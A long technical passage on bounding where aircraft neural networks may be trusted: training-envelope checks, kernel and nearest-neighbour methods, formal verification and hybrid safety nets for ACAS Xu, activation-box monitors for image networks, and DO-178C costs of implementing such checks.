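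The width of each bump depends on the distance to the nearest other record. With 1,000 records, a bump in a dense area can be about 2.6 times as wide as the median gap between neighbours. If a record's nearest neighbour is four median gaps away along some feature, the bump is about 0.4 median gaps wide in that direction. Isolated records therefore add little to the accepted region. This is cautious, but it may exclude rare valid conditions.

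With fixed widths, the accepted region grew further beyond the true boundary as the team added records, because the tails of more bumps added up, but when the widths were adapted to the data, the excess shrank instead. The team also proved that the accepted region converges to the true one as the number of records grows, but the proof assumes that the records are independent and spread evenly through the region, and flight records are neither.

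Repeated records raise the score around themselves and make the typical gap look smaller, which narrows all the bumps. The method therefore merges records that the recording equipment could not have distinguished. This requires a reliable figure for the equipment's resolution, since too coarse a value would merge conditions that really differ.

For simplicity, the bumps can stretch along each feature but cannot tilt. This is a drawback for data like the invented network's, which lie in a thin slanted band. In a two-dimensional test with 100 records in such a band, the overlap with the true region was 0.187 for these bumps and 0.261 for bumps that could tilt. With 1,000 records, the overlap for the untilted bumps was 0.808. Using the residual as a feature should help here too, because limits on the residual are parallel to one of the axes.

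If developers have examples of conditions to exclude, the method finds the excluded example with the highest score, shrinks the bump that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until every excluded example scores below a set limit. The team proved that this process always ends after a finite number of steps. In 72 test configurations, at most 5% of the valid points that had passed before the shrinking failed after it.

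### How the kernel method compares

The team compared several methods on regions of known shape, with 1,000 records in each. The scores below are average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every point inside the region above every point outside.

| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
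| Distance to neighbours, k = 5 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The kernel method clearly beats the hull on regions with gaps or bends, but its scores are almost identical to those of plain nearest-neighbour distance. Christensen and colleagues argue for it because it gives the same result whatever the order of the data and supports formal proofs. They do not claim that it estimates the region better than the alternatives. The Gaussian mixture, which describes all the data with at most eight large bumps, did best in four of the five cases. It also needs far less storage, so developers should try it before deciding to carry thousands of examples in the aircraft.

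The kernel method performed poorly in five dimensions. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86.4% of the points outside the true region, and its overlap with that region was below 0.03. Many more records lie within a few gaps of any point there, and their small contributions add up. For instance, ten bumps of height 0.2 give a score of 0.89, even though none of the ten records is close. Narrower bumps raised the overlap to as much as 0.645, but the team has no principled rule for choosing the width in higher dimensions.

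Split-conformal calibration avoids the fixed threshold. With a target rejection rate of 10% for valid points, the check rejected between 9.9% and 10.4% of them on average across the tests, including in the five-dimensional region. It still excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. These tests used independently drawn points, so the new points and the calibration points were exchangeable, as the method assumes.

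### The collision-avoidance tests

The team then applied the method to recorded states from two experimental collision-avoidance systems, which use neural networks to compress very large tables of advice. The vertical system, VCAS, advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and the horizontal system, HCAS, advises it to turn. For VCAS, each record contained the relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time until the two aircraft would be closest, and the previous advice.

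One test measured whether the method could leave out a region inside the data. The team excluded states with a vertical separation of up to 300 feet and no more than 8 seconds until closest approach. It built the accepted region from 20,000 of the remaining records and tested it on held-out points from the excluded region:

| Method | Excluded points accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| Kernel method | 4.2% |
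| Kernel method with examples to exclude | 0.55% |

The first two figures show the advantage of a local method, although plain nearest-neighbour distance might have done as well; the published comparison does not include it. The third figure depends on 62,192 examples from the region under test, so it gives no assurance about a dangerous region that nobody has identified. If developers can describe a region as simply as this one, they could exclude it exactly with two limits joined by "and".

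An aircraft that is 300 feet from another with 8 seconds left needs the advice urgently, so an operational check should reject such states only if the fallback function handles them better.

A second test used all 622,110 VCAS records and compared the accepted region with the system's known domain. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside that domain. But it accepted only 63.3% of the points inside the domain (a recall of 0.633), even at the most permissive threshold. At the threshold calibrated for 10% rejections, recall fell to 0.592. The corresponding recall figures for HCAS were 0.655 and 0.461.

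Recall is low because the recorded states, which the team took from earlier experiments, do not cover large parts of the known domain. Using only 5,000 of the VCAS records gave almost the same recall, which suggests that the missing conditions matter much more than the number of records. If the network's training data had the same gaps, rejecting inputs there is reasonable. If the training data covered the whole domain, the distance check would reject over a third of it without good reason, and a box would be better because the known domain is itself a box.

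The team chose the held-out calibration records individually at random, so the 10% target applies to another record from the same pool. If several records came from one encounter between aircraft, the rejection rate in a new encounter could be much higher.

These tests measured how well the method recovers a region, not the networks' errors, and a network can still be wrong inside that region. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds where the data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. The accepted region includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out valid conditions that don't. The team did not test the method on mislabelled data or on operating conditions that had changed since the recording. The team describes the result as one piece of evidence within a broader safety case.

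### A comparison from chemistry

Chemists have compared the same families of check against actual prediction errors. They use models to predict a chemical's properties from numerical descriptors of its structure, and call the region where a model is reliable its applicability domain. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) tested two small neural networks that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. Each used five descriptors and was trained on 378 compounds.

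The table gives the results for 108 compounds from a separate source. The error difference is the typical error on rejected compounds minus the typical error on accepted ones, on a logarithmic scale where 1 means a factor of ten. A useful check should give a large positive number.

| Check | Model 2: rejected | Model 2: error difference | Model 5: rejected | Model 5: error difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
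| Box | 2 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.37 | 21 | 0.05 |
| Distance to the mean | 5 | 0.16 | 6 | -0.28 |
| Distance to five neighbours | 11 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Kernel density | 46 | 0.37 | 47 | 0.46 |

The neighbour distance here is the average distance to the five nearest neighbours, where each distance is the sum of the differences in each descriptor. The study also used straight-line distance, but its published error differences for Model 2 are inconsistent with the accuracy figures beside them.

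The neighbour check is the best compromise in this table. It rejected 7% to 10% of the compounds, and the networks predicted those compounds clearly worse than the rest. The hull rejected two to three times as many compounds and separated good predictions from bad ones less well. The distance to the mean of the data, which accounts for correlations between descriptors, did worse still, since Model 5 was more accurate on the compounds this check rejected than on those it accepted. The box rejected almost no compounds, though the two it rejected for Model 2 had very large errors.

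These numbers are small, and a few badly predicted compounds can change them considerably. Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no single method was good enough for every case.

The density check also shows what can happen without a calibration set. It rejected about 30% of 95 compounds chosen at random from the same pool as the training compounds. Its threshold was a percentile of the densities at the training compounds, which were probably higher because each training compound had its own bump centred on it. A new compound has no such bump, so a threshold set from held-out compounds would have been fairer.

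Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues later gave each training compound its own distance threshold to allow for uneven data (*Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, 2013). Materials scientists use similar checks. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) cites a study in which prediction errors generally grew with distance from the training data. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a density based on nearest neighbours that correlates with the errors of models of atomic interactions.

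Prediction error increases with distance from the training data only on average. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) points out that a compound well inside the domain can have a larger error than one further out. It also reports that measures using information from the model identify unreliable predictions better than measures based on the input alone.

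## Confining a network to the region in which it has been verified

A training envelope gives only indirect evidence that a network's output is correct. Formal verification provides a different reason to draw a boundary. It proves mathematically that the output meets some condition for every input in a stated region, including untested inputs. The proof does not cover inputs outside the region, so a runtime check has to discard the network's output there.

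### From a conditional proof to a claim about operation

Let B be the region and P the condition. The proof establishes this statement:

if x is in B, then f(x) satisfies P

The proof covers only inputs in B, and the aircraft may receive inputs outside it. If a check tests each input x and passes on f(x) only when x is in B, every network output that reaches the aircraft satisfies P. For inputs outside B, the fallback function supplies the output, so the whole system satisfies P only if the fallback function does too.

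A condition does not need a proof if the aircraft can test it from the network's input and output with little computation. For example, suppose the invented network's elevator correction must never exceed 3 degrees. The developers could prove this for every input in a box and then check in flight that each input is inside the box, but a limiter that caps the output at 3 degrees gives the same guarantee with two comparisons. A proof is more useful when the aircraft cannot test the condition itself, for example because the right answers are in a table that is too large to carry.

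### A property of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, selects one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed the advice beforehand and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a verification tool of the same name, reports that the table needs more than 2 GB of memory, while 45 small networks trained to replace it need less than 3 MB.

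*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the system chooses an advisory. The system uses the previous advisory and the time until loss of vertical separation to select one of the 45 networks. That network takes the other five inputs and computes a score for each advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

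Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, give one of the properties that researchers have verified: if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system, the system should not alert. As an input box, this becomes:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | D | Largest distance the network covers |
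| Direction of the intruder | -180° | 180° |
| Heading of the intruder relative to own heading | -180° | 180° |
| Own speed | V₁ | Highest speed the network covers |
| Intruder's speed | Lowest speed the network covers | V₂ |

The output condition is:

score(clear of conflict) < score(a), where a is any of the four turns

D, V₁ and V₂ are fixed thresholds that define "distant" and "much slower", with V₂ far below V₁. The two angles can take any value, so a runtime check of this box needs only three comparisons in addition to the network's ordinary range checks.

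### How a tool proves a property over a box

The simplest verification method carries intervals through the network. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2, two units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1), and the output a − b. The output is never negative because a is always at least as large as b. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this relationship. It puts a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so it can only place the output between −1 and 2 and cannot prove that the output is never negative.

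Splitting the input range at x = 1 solves the problem. In the lower half, a lies between 0 and 1 and b is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 1. In the upper half, a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. The output therefore cannot be negative in either half. This is one reason verification tools divide a region into many small boxes.

An exact solver such as Reluplex instead searches over the combinations of units that are on and units that are at zero. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The solver can rule out most of them in groups, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

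Properties like the one above apply only to parts of the input space. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. In 125 of them, the proof ruled out every wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it ruled out only particular ones. A system could check in flight whether an input falls in one of these regions and use the network only when it does, but it would need another source of advice for all other inputs.

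### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) designed a system that also covers inputs outside the verified region. They argued that a list of avoidance properties with no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard would not be enough for certification. They instead used the lookup table, which authorities had already accepted, as the requirement and looked for every place where the network might differ from it.

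The team first divided the input space into boxes. The table holds scores for selected values of each input, and neighbouring values set the bounds of each box. With all five inputs, this gives about 36.8 million boxes. To keep the work manageable, the team fixed the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only the case with no time left until loss of vertical separation. That left 304,000 boxes in three inputs: the distance to the intruder and the two angles.

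For each box, they compared the advisories that the network could give anywhere inside it with those that the table gives at its corners:

advisories(network, box) ⊆ advisories(table, box)

If the advisory at every corner of a box is "strong left", the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the corner advisories differ, the network may give any of them at any point in the box. The table gave a single advisory in 87% of the boxes.

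To prove the property, the team first ran DeepPoly on the boxes, which took about 15 minutes. DeepPoly computes a set that includes every possible output but may also include impossible ones, so it can either prove that the property holds or return "unknown". The team then ran the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet on the undecided boxes, which took another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

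The aircraft stores a list of the boxes that failed and the part of the original table that covers them. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current input. The system uses the table if that box is on the list and the network otherwise. The team calls the stored part of the table a safety net. Unlike the fallback functions considered so far, it gives exactly the advice that the requirement specifies.

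### What the hybrid proof covers

The published proof applies only at the two fixed speeds, about 260 and 245 knots. A check that enforced this region would reject almost every real encounter, because aircraft rarely fly at exactly those speeds. Damour and colleagues justify the choice by saying that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, and that the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. That is a reasonable way to test a design, but it does not prove anything about other speeds. The full five-input space has 121 times as many boxes. If each box took the same time, the exact solvers would need roughly eight to ten months on the same computer, and five-input boxes are probably harder than three-input ones, but the work is easy to split between computers.

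The condition also falls short of exact agreement with the table. Implementations of the table usually interpolate between stored points. Suppose that halfway between two corners the scores are as follows:

| Advisory | Score at one corner | Score at the other | Interpolated score halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Strong right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Clear of conflict | 4 | 4 | 4 |

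The interpolated table gives "clear of conflict" halfway between the two corners, although it gives that advisory at neither corner. A network that gave "strong left" there would pass the test while differing from the table. Developers could detect such differences by computing the table's advisories throughout each box, not just at the corners.

### The size of the hybrid system

The published memory figures conflict. Damour and colleagues store the position of each failed box in 24 bytes (two opposite corners, three coordinates each, four bytes per coordinate). Their text gives a total of 4.1 kB for a network with six hidden layers of 50 units and 4.0 kB for one whose layers shrink from 128 units to 16. Each total corresponds to about 170 failed boxes. For the networks from earlier work at Stanford, the total is 974 kB, or about 41,000 boxes.

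*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) quotes 162 kB and 39 kB for the best two designs from the same work, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,600 failed boxes. Even 6,750 boxes are 2.2% of the total, so on either account the network handles nearly all of the restricted space, whereas the Stanford networks failed in about 13% of it. These memory totals cover only the positions of the boxes, and storing the table's scores for them takes more memory.

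Christensen and colleagues also quote 122 MB for the networks with layers of equal width. One network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs has 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes each, these take about 53 kB, so 45 such networks take 2.4 MB. That agrees with the less than 3 MB reported in *Reluplex* and the 3 MB that Pagetti (2023) gives in a talk on the project. The 122 MB figure is therefore probably a mistake or counts something else.

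Christensen and colleagues report that the networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. These averages are less impressive than they look. Damour and colleagues found that 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave this answer would be right 95% of the time there. Below 5,000 feet, where a wrong turn is most dangerous, only 15% are "clear of conflict", and the networks' accuracy fell as the distance decreased. The safety net is valuable because it corrects errors wherever they occur, even if they are rare on average.

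*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) further developed the certification argument for the ACAS Xu design, following the industry standard then in preparation.

### Testing every grid point

Christensen and colleagues replaced the proofs with exhaustive testing on two open-source collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran each network at every point of its table's grid and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point before it checks the stored advisories or runs the network, so the network receives only inputs that the team has tested.

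Because the grid contains every input the network can receive, the team could train and test on the same data. In its guidance, EASA asks for limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, the limits derived from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. This network receives no new inputs, so the difference is zero.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
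|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4,096 mebibytes (MiB, 1,048,576 bytes each) or more that the full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. Their system only has to return one advisory per grid point, and a plain array with one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. The array would be smaller than the networks with their exceptions, and it would need no network. The team estimates that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the VCAS array to about 17 MiB.

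The comparison might be different for a real ACAS Xu. The team estimates that each ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion points, so even one byte per point would take more than a gigabyte. Nobody has published how many exceptions a network would leave at that scale.

Rounding has a drawback too, because it can misplace the intruder. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of about 1,600 feet. Damour and colleagues' proofs avoid this problem because they cover the space between grid points.

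A range check must also come before the rounding. The HCAS grid ends at 56,000 feet, while the standard requires ACAS Xu to track intruders approaching head-on from about 85,000 feet. Without a range check, the system would round the distance of an intruder 80,000 feet away to 56,000 feet and treat it as one the team had tested.

### Boxes on the values inside an image network

An input box like the one for ACAS Xu is not useful for a camera network. Nobody can write limits on 19 million pixel values that describe images of a runway, and the network is usually too large to verify from end to end. Its later layers work with far fewer values, so developers can record the ranges of those values over the training images and then prove that the layers that follow have a given property within those ranges.

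Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe how to record the ranges for a network that classifies images. They run every training image through the network and note the values in a chosen layer, usually one near the output. They keep only the images that the network classified correctly, because in their experiments this helped the monitor catch more unfamiliar images. Within each class, they group images with similar values and record the minimum and maximum of each value, which together define a box for the group. In flight, the monitor accepts the network's predicted class if the layer's values lie in one of the boxes for that class.

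Their small worked example has a layer with two values. The four training inputs of one class produce these pairs:

(0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48)

The box for the first class therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first value and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. The box for the second class runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If a new input produces (0.02, 0.33) but the network predicts the first class, the monitor rejects the prediction. A monitor that ignored the predicted class would accept the prediction, because these values are normal for the second class.

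A monitor built this way never rejects an input used to build it. But as Henzinger and colleagues point out, an input whose values fall inside a box does not necessarily belong to the predicted class. An unfamiliar object can produce ordinary values in the monitored layer.

### The box as an assumption in a proof

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* how such a box can be used in a proof. The developers cut the network after the monitored layer and use a solver to check whether any combination of values inside the box makes the remaining layers produce an unsafe output. If none does, no image whose values at that layer stay inside the box can produce an unsafe output. The solver does not have to consider the image or the earlier layers. The proof assumes that the values stay inside the box, and the monitor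 enforces this in flight.

Suppose the rest of a network computes a steering command in degrees from the two values in the example, v₁ and v₂:

command = 2v₁ − v₂

Suppose also that any command above 0.8 degrees is unsafe. Inside the box for the class with the higher values, the largest possible command is 2 × 0.52 − 0.45 = 0.59 degrees, so the proof succeeds. Without the box, v₁ could be arbitrarily large, and so could the command.

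Widening the box reduces false alarms but makes the proof harder. With a margin of δ on every side, the largest command becomes 0.59 + 3δ, so the proof succeeds only while δ is at most 0.07. A margin of 0.1 would allow commands of up to 0.89 degrees. The proof also requires every value to be within its limits. If the monitor allows even one violation, as some designs do, the proof no longer applies to the inputs it accepts.

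In this example, an output limiter would again do the same job. The proof is more useful for conditions that combine many outputs, or when developers want to know before flight that a limiter will not have to intervene. The box has to contain the values the aircraft computes, so the proof depends on the earlier layers running correctly but not on what they have learned.

### Robust construction and empty corners

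A fixed margin on internal values is hard to justify because those values have no physical unit. Robust construction derives the margin from an error in the input. For each training input, developers calculate the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could reach if every input value changed by up to ε. They then set each neuron's limits to the lowest and highest of these values across all training inputs.

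For example, if a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, an error of up to 0.01 in each input changes the result by at most 0.03, so the developers widen that unit's range by 0.03 on each side. They then carry the intervals forward through the later layers. The resulting monitor always accepts a training input with sensor noise of up to ε, which gives the margin a physical meaning. However, the intervals become too wide as they pass through many layers, as in the example with x between 0 and 2. The boxes for a deep network may be so wide that the monitor rejects almost nothing and the proof fails.

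Like boxes on raw inputs, these boxes have corners that contain no training data. In the example, the pair (0.30, 0.51) lies at a corner of the box, but no training input produced a low first value with a high second one. A proof can fail at such a corner because of a combination that never occurs. Grouping the training images and giving each group its own box removes much of the empty space. The developers then have to complete a proof for each box, but the boxes are smaller and usually easier to verify.

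### Counting the limits that an input exceeds

Using many small boxes brings back the problem of ordinary inputs falling outside them. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* replaces the yes-or-no decision with a score. The method counts how many limits the input exceeds for each box of the predicted class and takes the lowest count as the score. An alternative score adds up how far the values lie beyond their limits. When the predicted class is uncertain, the method can also average the scores over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities.

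The number of boxes for each class is the square root of its number of training images, rounded down. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, has 500 training images per class, so each class has up to 22 boxes with about 23 images in each. If a new image is comparable with those 23, each of its values has about a 2/24, or 8%, chance of falling outside the recorded range. An ordinary image would then have about 43 violations on average in a layer with 512 values. A strict check would probably reject nearly every image, but a score can still distinguish an image with 43 violations from one with 150.

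The method also monitors convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For each filter, it records the minimum result, the maximum result and the fraction of positions where the result is positive. Recording a separate range for each position would make the monitor sensitive to where an object appears.

The team tested the method with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows the percentage of the time that a random image from another data set scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. The "different" images include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, and the "similar" ones are photographs of other kinds of object.

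| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-100, different | CIFAR-100, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| With the last two convolutional layers | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| With the last four convolutional layers | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Monitoring more layers helps to detect very different images but can make similar ones harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 and the default two convolutional layers, the score ranks an ordinary photograph above a similar unfamiliar one in more than a fifth of pairs. Similar images are the more relevant test for a runway detector, because a motorway is more likely to cause an error than a handwritten digit. Results also depend on which numbers the monitor records. Used alone, the fraction of positive positions gave the best result of all on very different images with CIFAR-10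 (95.8%), but the worst on similar images with CIFAR-100 (72.1%).

With the better detection method, the proof no longer covers every input that the monitor accepts. If the monitor accepts inputs that exceed 20 limits, the values in the layer may be outside every box that the solver examined. The method also scales most of its recorded numbers so that only their proportions matter. Multiplying all of them by ten would not change their score, but it could greatly increase the output. A developer who wants both benefits could use a strict check on one wide box for the proof and use the score separately to look for unfamiliar images.

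### Which properties a proof can cover

Verification works best for conditions on a single output, such as a limit on a command, agreement with a table, or local robustness. Local robustness means that the answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen point. When a condition does not hold for every input, some tools can still bound how often it fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output from the ACAS Xu networks. Those bounds depend on how likely each input is, which is hard to know for rare encounters.

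A collision depends on a sequence of advisories, so a proof about each one separately may not be enough. Most earlier work had verified only the networks' outputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft and found that the networks were unsafe.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines network verification with reachability analysis to cover sequences of advisories. The analysis starts from a set of possible positions, finds every advisory the network could give there, calculates where the aircraft could be at the next step, and repeats. The paper applies this method to notional systems rather than the operational one. If developers rely on such a proof, their runtime check has to cover the proof's assumptions about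 the aircraft's motion as well as the network's inputs. An intruder that turns more sharply than the analysis allowed can invalidate the proof even while every input is in range.

Developers often cannot formally state the important properties of a network that processes camera images. They can prove that the left edge of a detected runway is always to the left of the right edge, but not that the runway is really there, because no formula defines which images contain a runway.

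### Whether the reference answers are right

A network proven to agree with its training labels or lookup table will repeat any mistakes in them. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues identified the conditions under which advice from ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, is safe under a precise set of assumptions. They then found cases in which the advice of the then-current version conflicted with their theorem. A hybrid system that reproduced that version perfectly would give the same conflicting advice.

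The table is also limited to one intruder, although a drone may meet several, as Perotto (2024) notes in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*. No region defined over the inputs for one intruder can exclude an encounter in which a second aircraft makes the recommended turn dangerous.

*Reluplex* reports that a network can outperform the ACAS Xu table because the network's output varies continuously between the table's stored points. Damour and colleagues' test would count such an improvement as a failure if it led to an advisory not given at any corner of the box, and the system would return to the table. That is the right choice for certification, since the authorities accepted the table, but it means the proof shows only that the network agrees with the table, not that it is safe.

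The same problem affects local robustness. If someone marked the wrong corner of a runway in a training image, a proof that small changes to the image do not move the network's answer might only show that the answer stays wrong under those changes.

### When the verified region differs from the training envelope

The ACAS Xu networks learned from the entire table, so every input within the table's limits is inside the training envelope. The verified region is smaller because the proof failed in some boxes. An envelope check would accept inputs from those boxes, although the network may give the wrong advisory there.

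For the invented network, the verified region is likely to be larger than the region the training data cover. Its developers might prove a limit on the elevator correction for the whole box of inputs, although the training data leave most of that box empty. The faulty vane's reading of 18 degrees lies in the empty part. The proof is still valid there, so the correction stays within its limit, but that correction may be quite wrong for an aircraft whose true angle of attack is 3 degrees.

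The choice of check therefore depends on what has been proved about the network. If the proof shows that the network gives the required answer throughout the region, which is the goal of the hybrid design, it is enough to check that the input lies in the verified region, and the amount of training data there no longer matters. If the proof shows only that the output stays within certain limits, the developers still need the training envelope as evidence that the output is accurate, and the system should use the network only when the input passes both checks.

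## Implementing and verifying the check as airborne software

Whichever boundary the developers choose, the check installed on the aircraft consists of a short program and a file of numbers. The main argument for envelope checks is that engineers can verify both with the methods they already use for conventional avionics, whereas those methods work poorly for neural networks. Engineers can verify the program this way for almost every type of check, but whether they can verify the numbers this way depends heavily on the type.

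### What DO-178C examines

Authorities normally accept DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, as the basis for approving airborne software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Engineers assign the level when they analyse the whole aircraft and its systems, usually under a companion standard, ARP4754B. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe monitors for the electric aircraft of the German manufacturer Volocopter and treat the monitor as a safety-critical component that needs the same stages of evaluation as the components it observes. If nobody can show that the network is reliable enough by itself, the safety argument depends on the envelope check and the fallback function, so the check may need a high level too.

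Development starts with requirements that a test can confirm. For a box envelope, a requirement might be: "Reject the input within 100 milliseconds if any value is missing, is more than 200 milliseconds old or lies outside its limits." The developers derive tests from each requirement, including tests with abnormal inputs, and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, so the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

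A box on five inputs has ten conditions joined by "and". Two tests achieve decision coverage, one with an accepted input and one with a rejected input. Level A requires eleven tests, one with an input that satisfies all ten conditions and ten with inputs that each violate a different condition.

These numbers depend on how the programmer writes the check. A loop that compares each input with a pair of limits from a table contains only two comparisons. Three tests cover it even at level A: an accepted input, one with a value too low and one with a value too high. The other eight limits may never have caused a rejection. A nearest-neighbour search is also a short loop, so a handful of tests can cover its code while most of the stored examples have no effect on any result. Full code coverage can therefore leave much of an envelope check's behaviour untested, because most of that behaviour comes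 from its data.

DO-178C also calls for reviews of memory use, arithmetic and worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program can take on the aircraft's computer for any input. These reviews differ between the types of check:

| Check | Running time | Arithmetic to review | Stored numbers to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Fixed | Comparisons | An engineer can judge each limit |
| Box with residuals | Fixed | A few additions and subtractions | An engineer can judge each limit |
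| Hull as inequalities | Fixed | Sums of products | A tool must test every training point against every inequality |
| Hull as a linear program | Varies with the input | Repeated divisions and a tolerance for zero | A tool must confirm that no vertex is missing |
| Nearest neighbour | Fixed if the search visits every example | Squares and sums | A tool must compare every example with its recording |
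| Kernel | Fixed if it adds every bump | Exponentials and logarithms | As for nearest neighbour, plus the width of every bump |

A box is also easier to test exhaustively because it checks each input separately. If the five inputs arrive as 16-bit words, each can take 65,536 values, so 327,680 tests cover every value of every input. A single residual that combines three such inputs would need about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tests to cover every combination.

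### A computing budget for five inputs

The next table assumes five inputs and four bytes per stored number. The larger data set has the 622,110 VCAS records that Christensen and colleagues used. Each record has five values, but the intruder's vertical speed is always zero, so a real check could drop it and do a fifth less work.

| Check | Memory for data | Work per query |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 40 bytes | 10 comparisons |
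| Hull with 100 vertices, as inequalities | Up to 223 kB | Up to 46,560 multiplications and 9,312 comparisons |
| Hull with 100 vertices, as a linear program | 2 kB | Roughly 600 multiplications per step, with a varying number of steps |
| Nearest neighbour, 5,000 examples | 100 kB | 25,000 differences, each squared |
| Nearest neighbour, 622,110 examples | 12.4 MB | 3.1 million differences, each squared |
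| Kernel, 622,110 examples | 24.9 MB | 3.1 million differences and 622,110 exponentials |

At the A330's rate of one check every 40 milliseconds, the full nearest-neighbour search would compute 78 million differences and read 311 MB of stored values every second. A collision-avoidance system that chooses an advisory once a second would need a twenty-fifth of that. Searching 5,000 examples is a small load at either rate, and in the VCAS tests a subset of that size gave almost the same accepted region as the full set.

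Faster search methods reduce the average time, but the time budget has to cover the slowest case. With k = 1, the search can stop as soon as it finds an example within the threshold. But the search has to visit every example before the check can reject an input, which is when the fallback function must take over promptly. Search trees skip most examples for a typical input but may visit nearly all of them for an unfavourable one.

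Christensen and colleagues tested a shortcut for their kernel check that adds up only the nearest bumps. With 600,000 examples in five dimensions, the exact calculation took 3.17 seconds for 10,000 queries on a desktop computer. Keeping the 512 nearest bumps took 1.52 seconds and changed 3.2% of the decisions, while keeping 128 took 0.63 seconds and changed 7.1%. Omitting bumps can only lower the score, so every changed decision was an extra rejection. Developers who use this shortcut should calibrate the threshold with the shortened calculation, because the aircraft will run that version. They would also need to measure the worst-case time on the aircraft's own computer, since these times are averages over a batch.

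### Running a hull check in fixed time

With 100 vertices and five inputs, a hull stored as inequalities can need about twice as many multiplications as a search over 5,000 examples.

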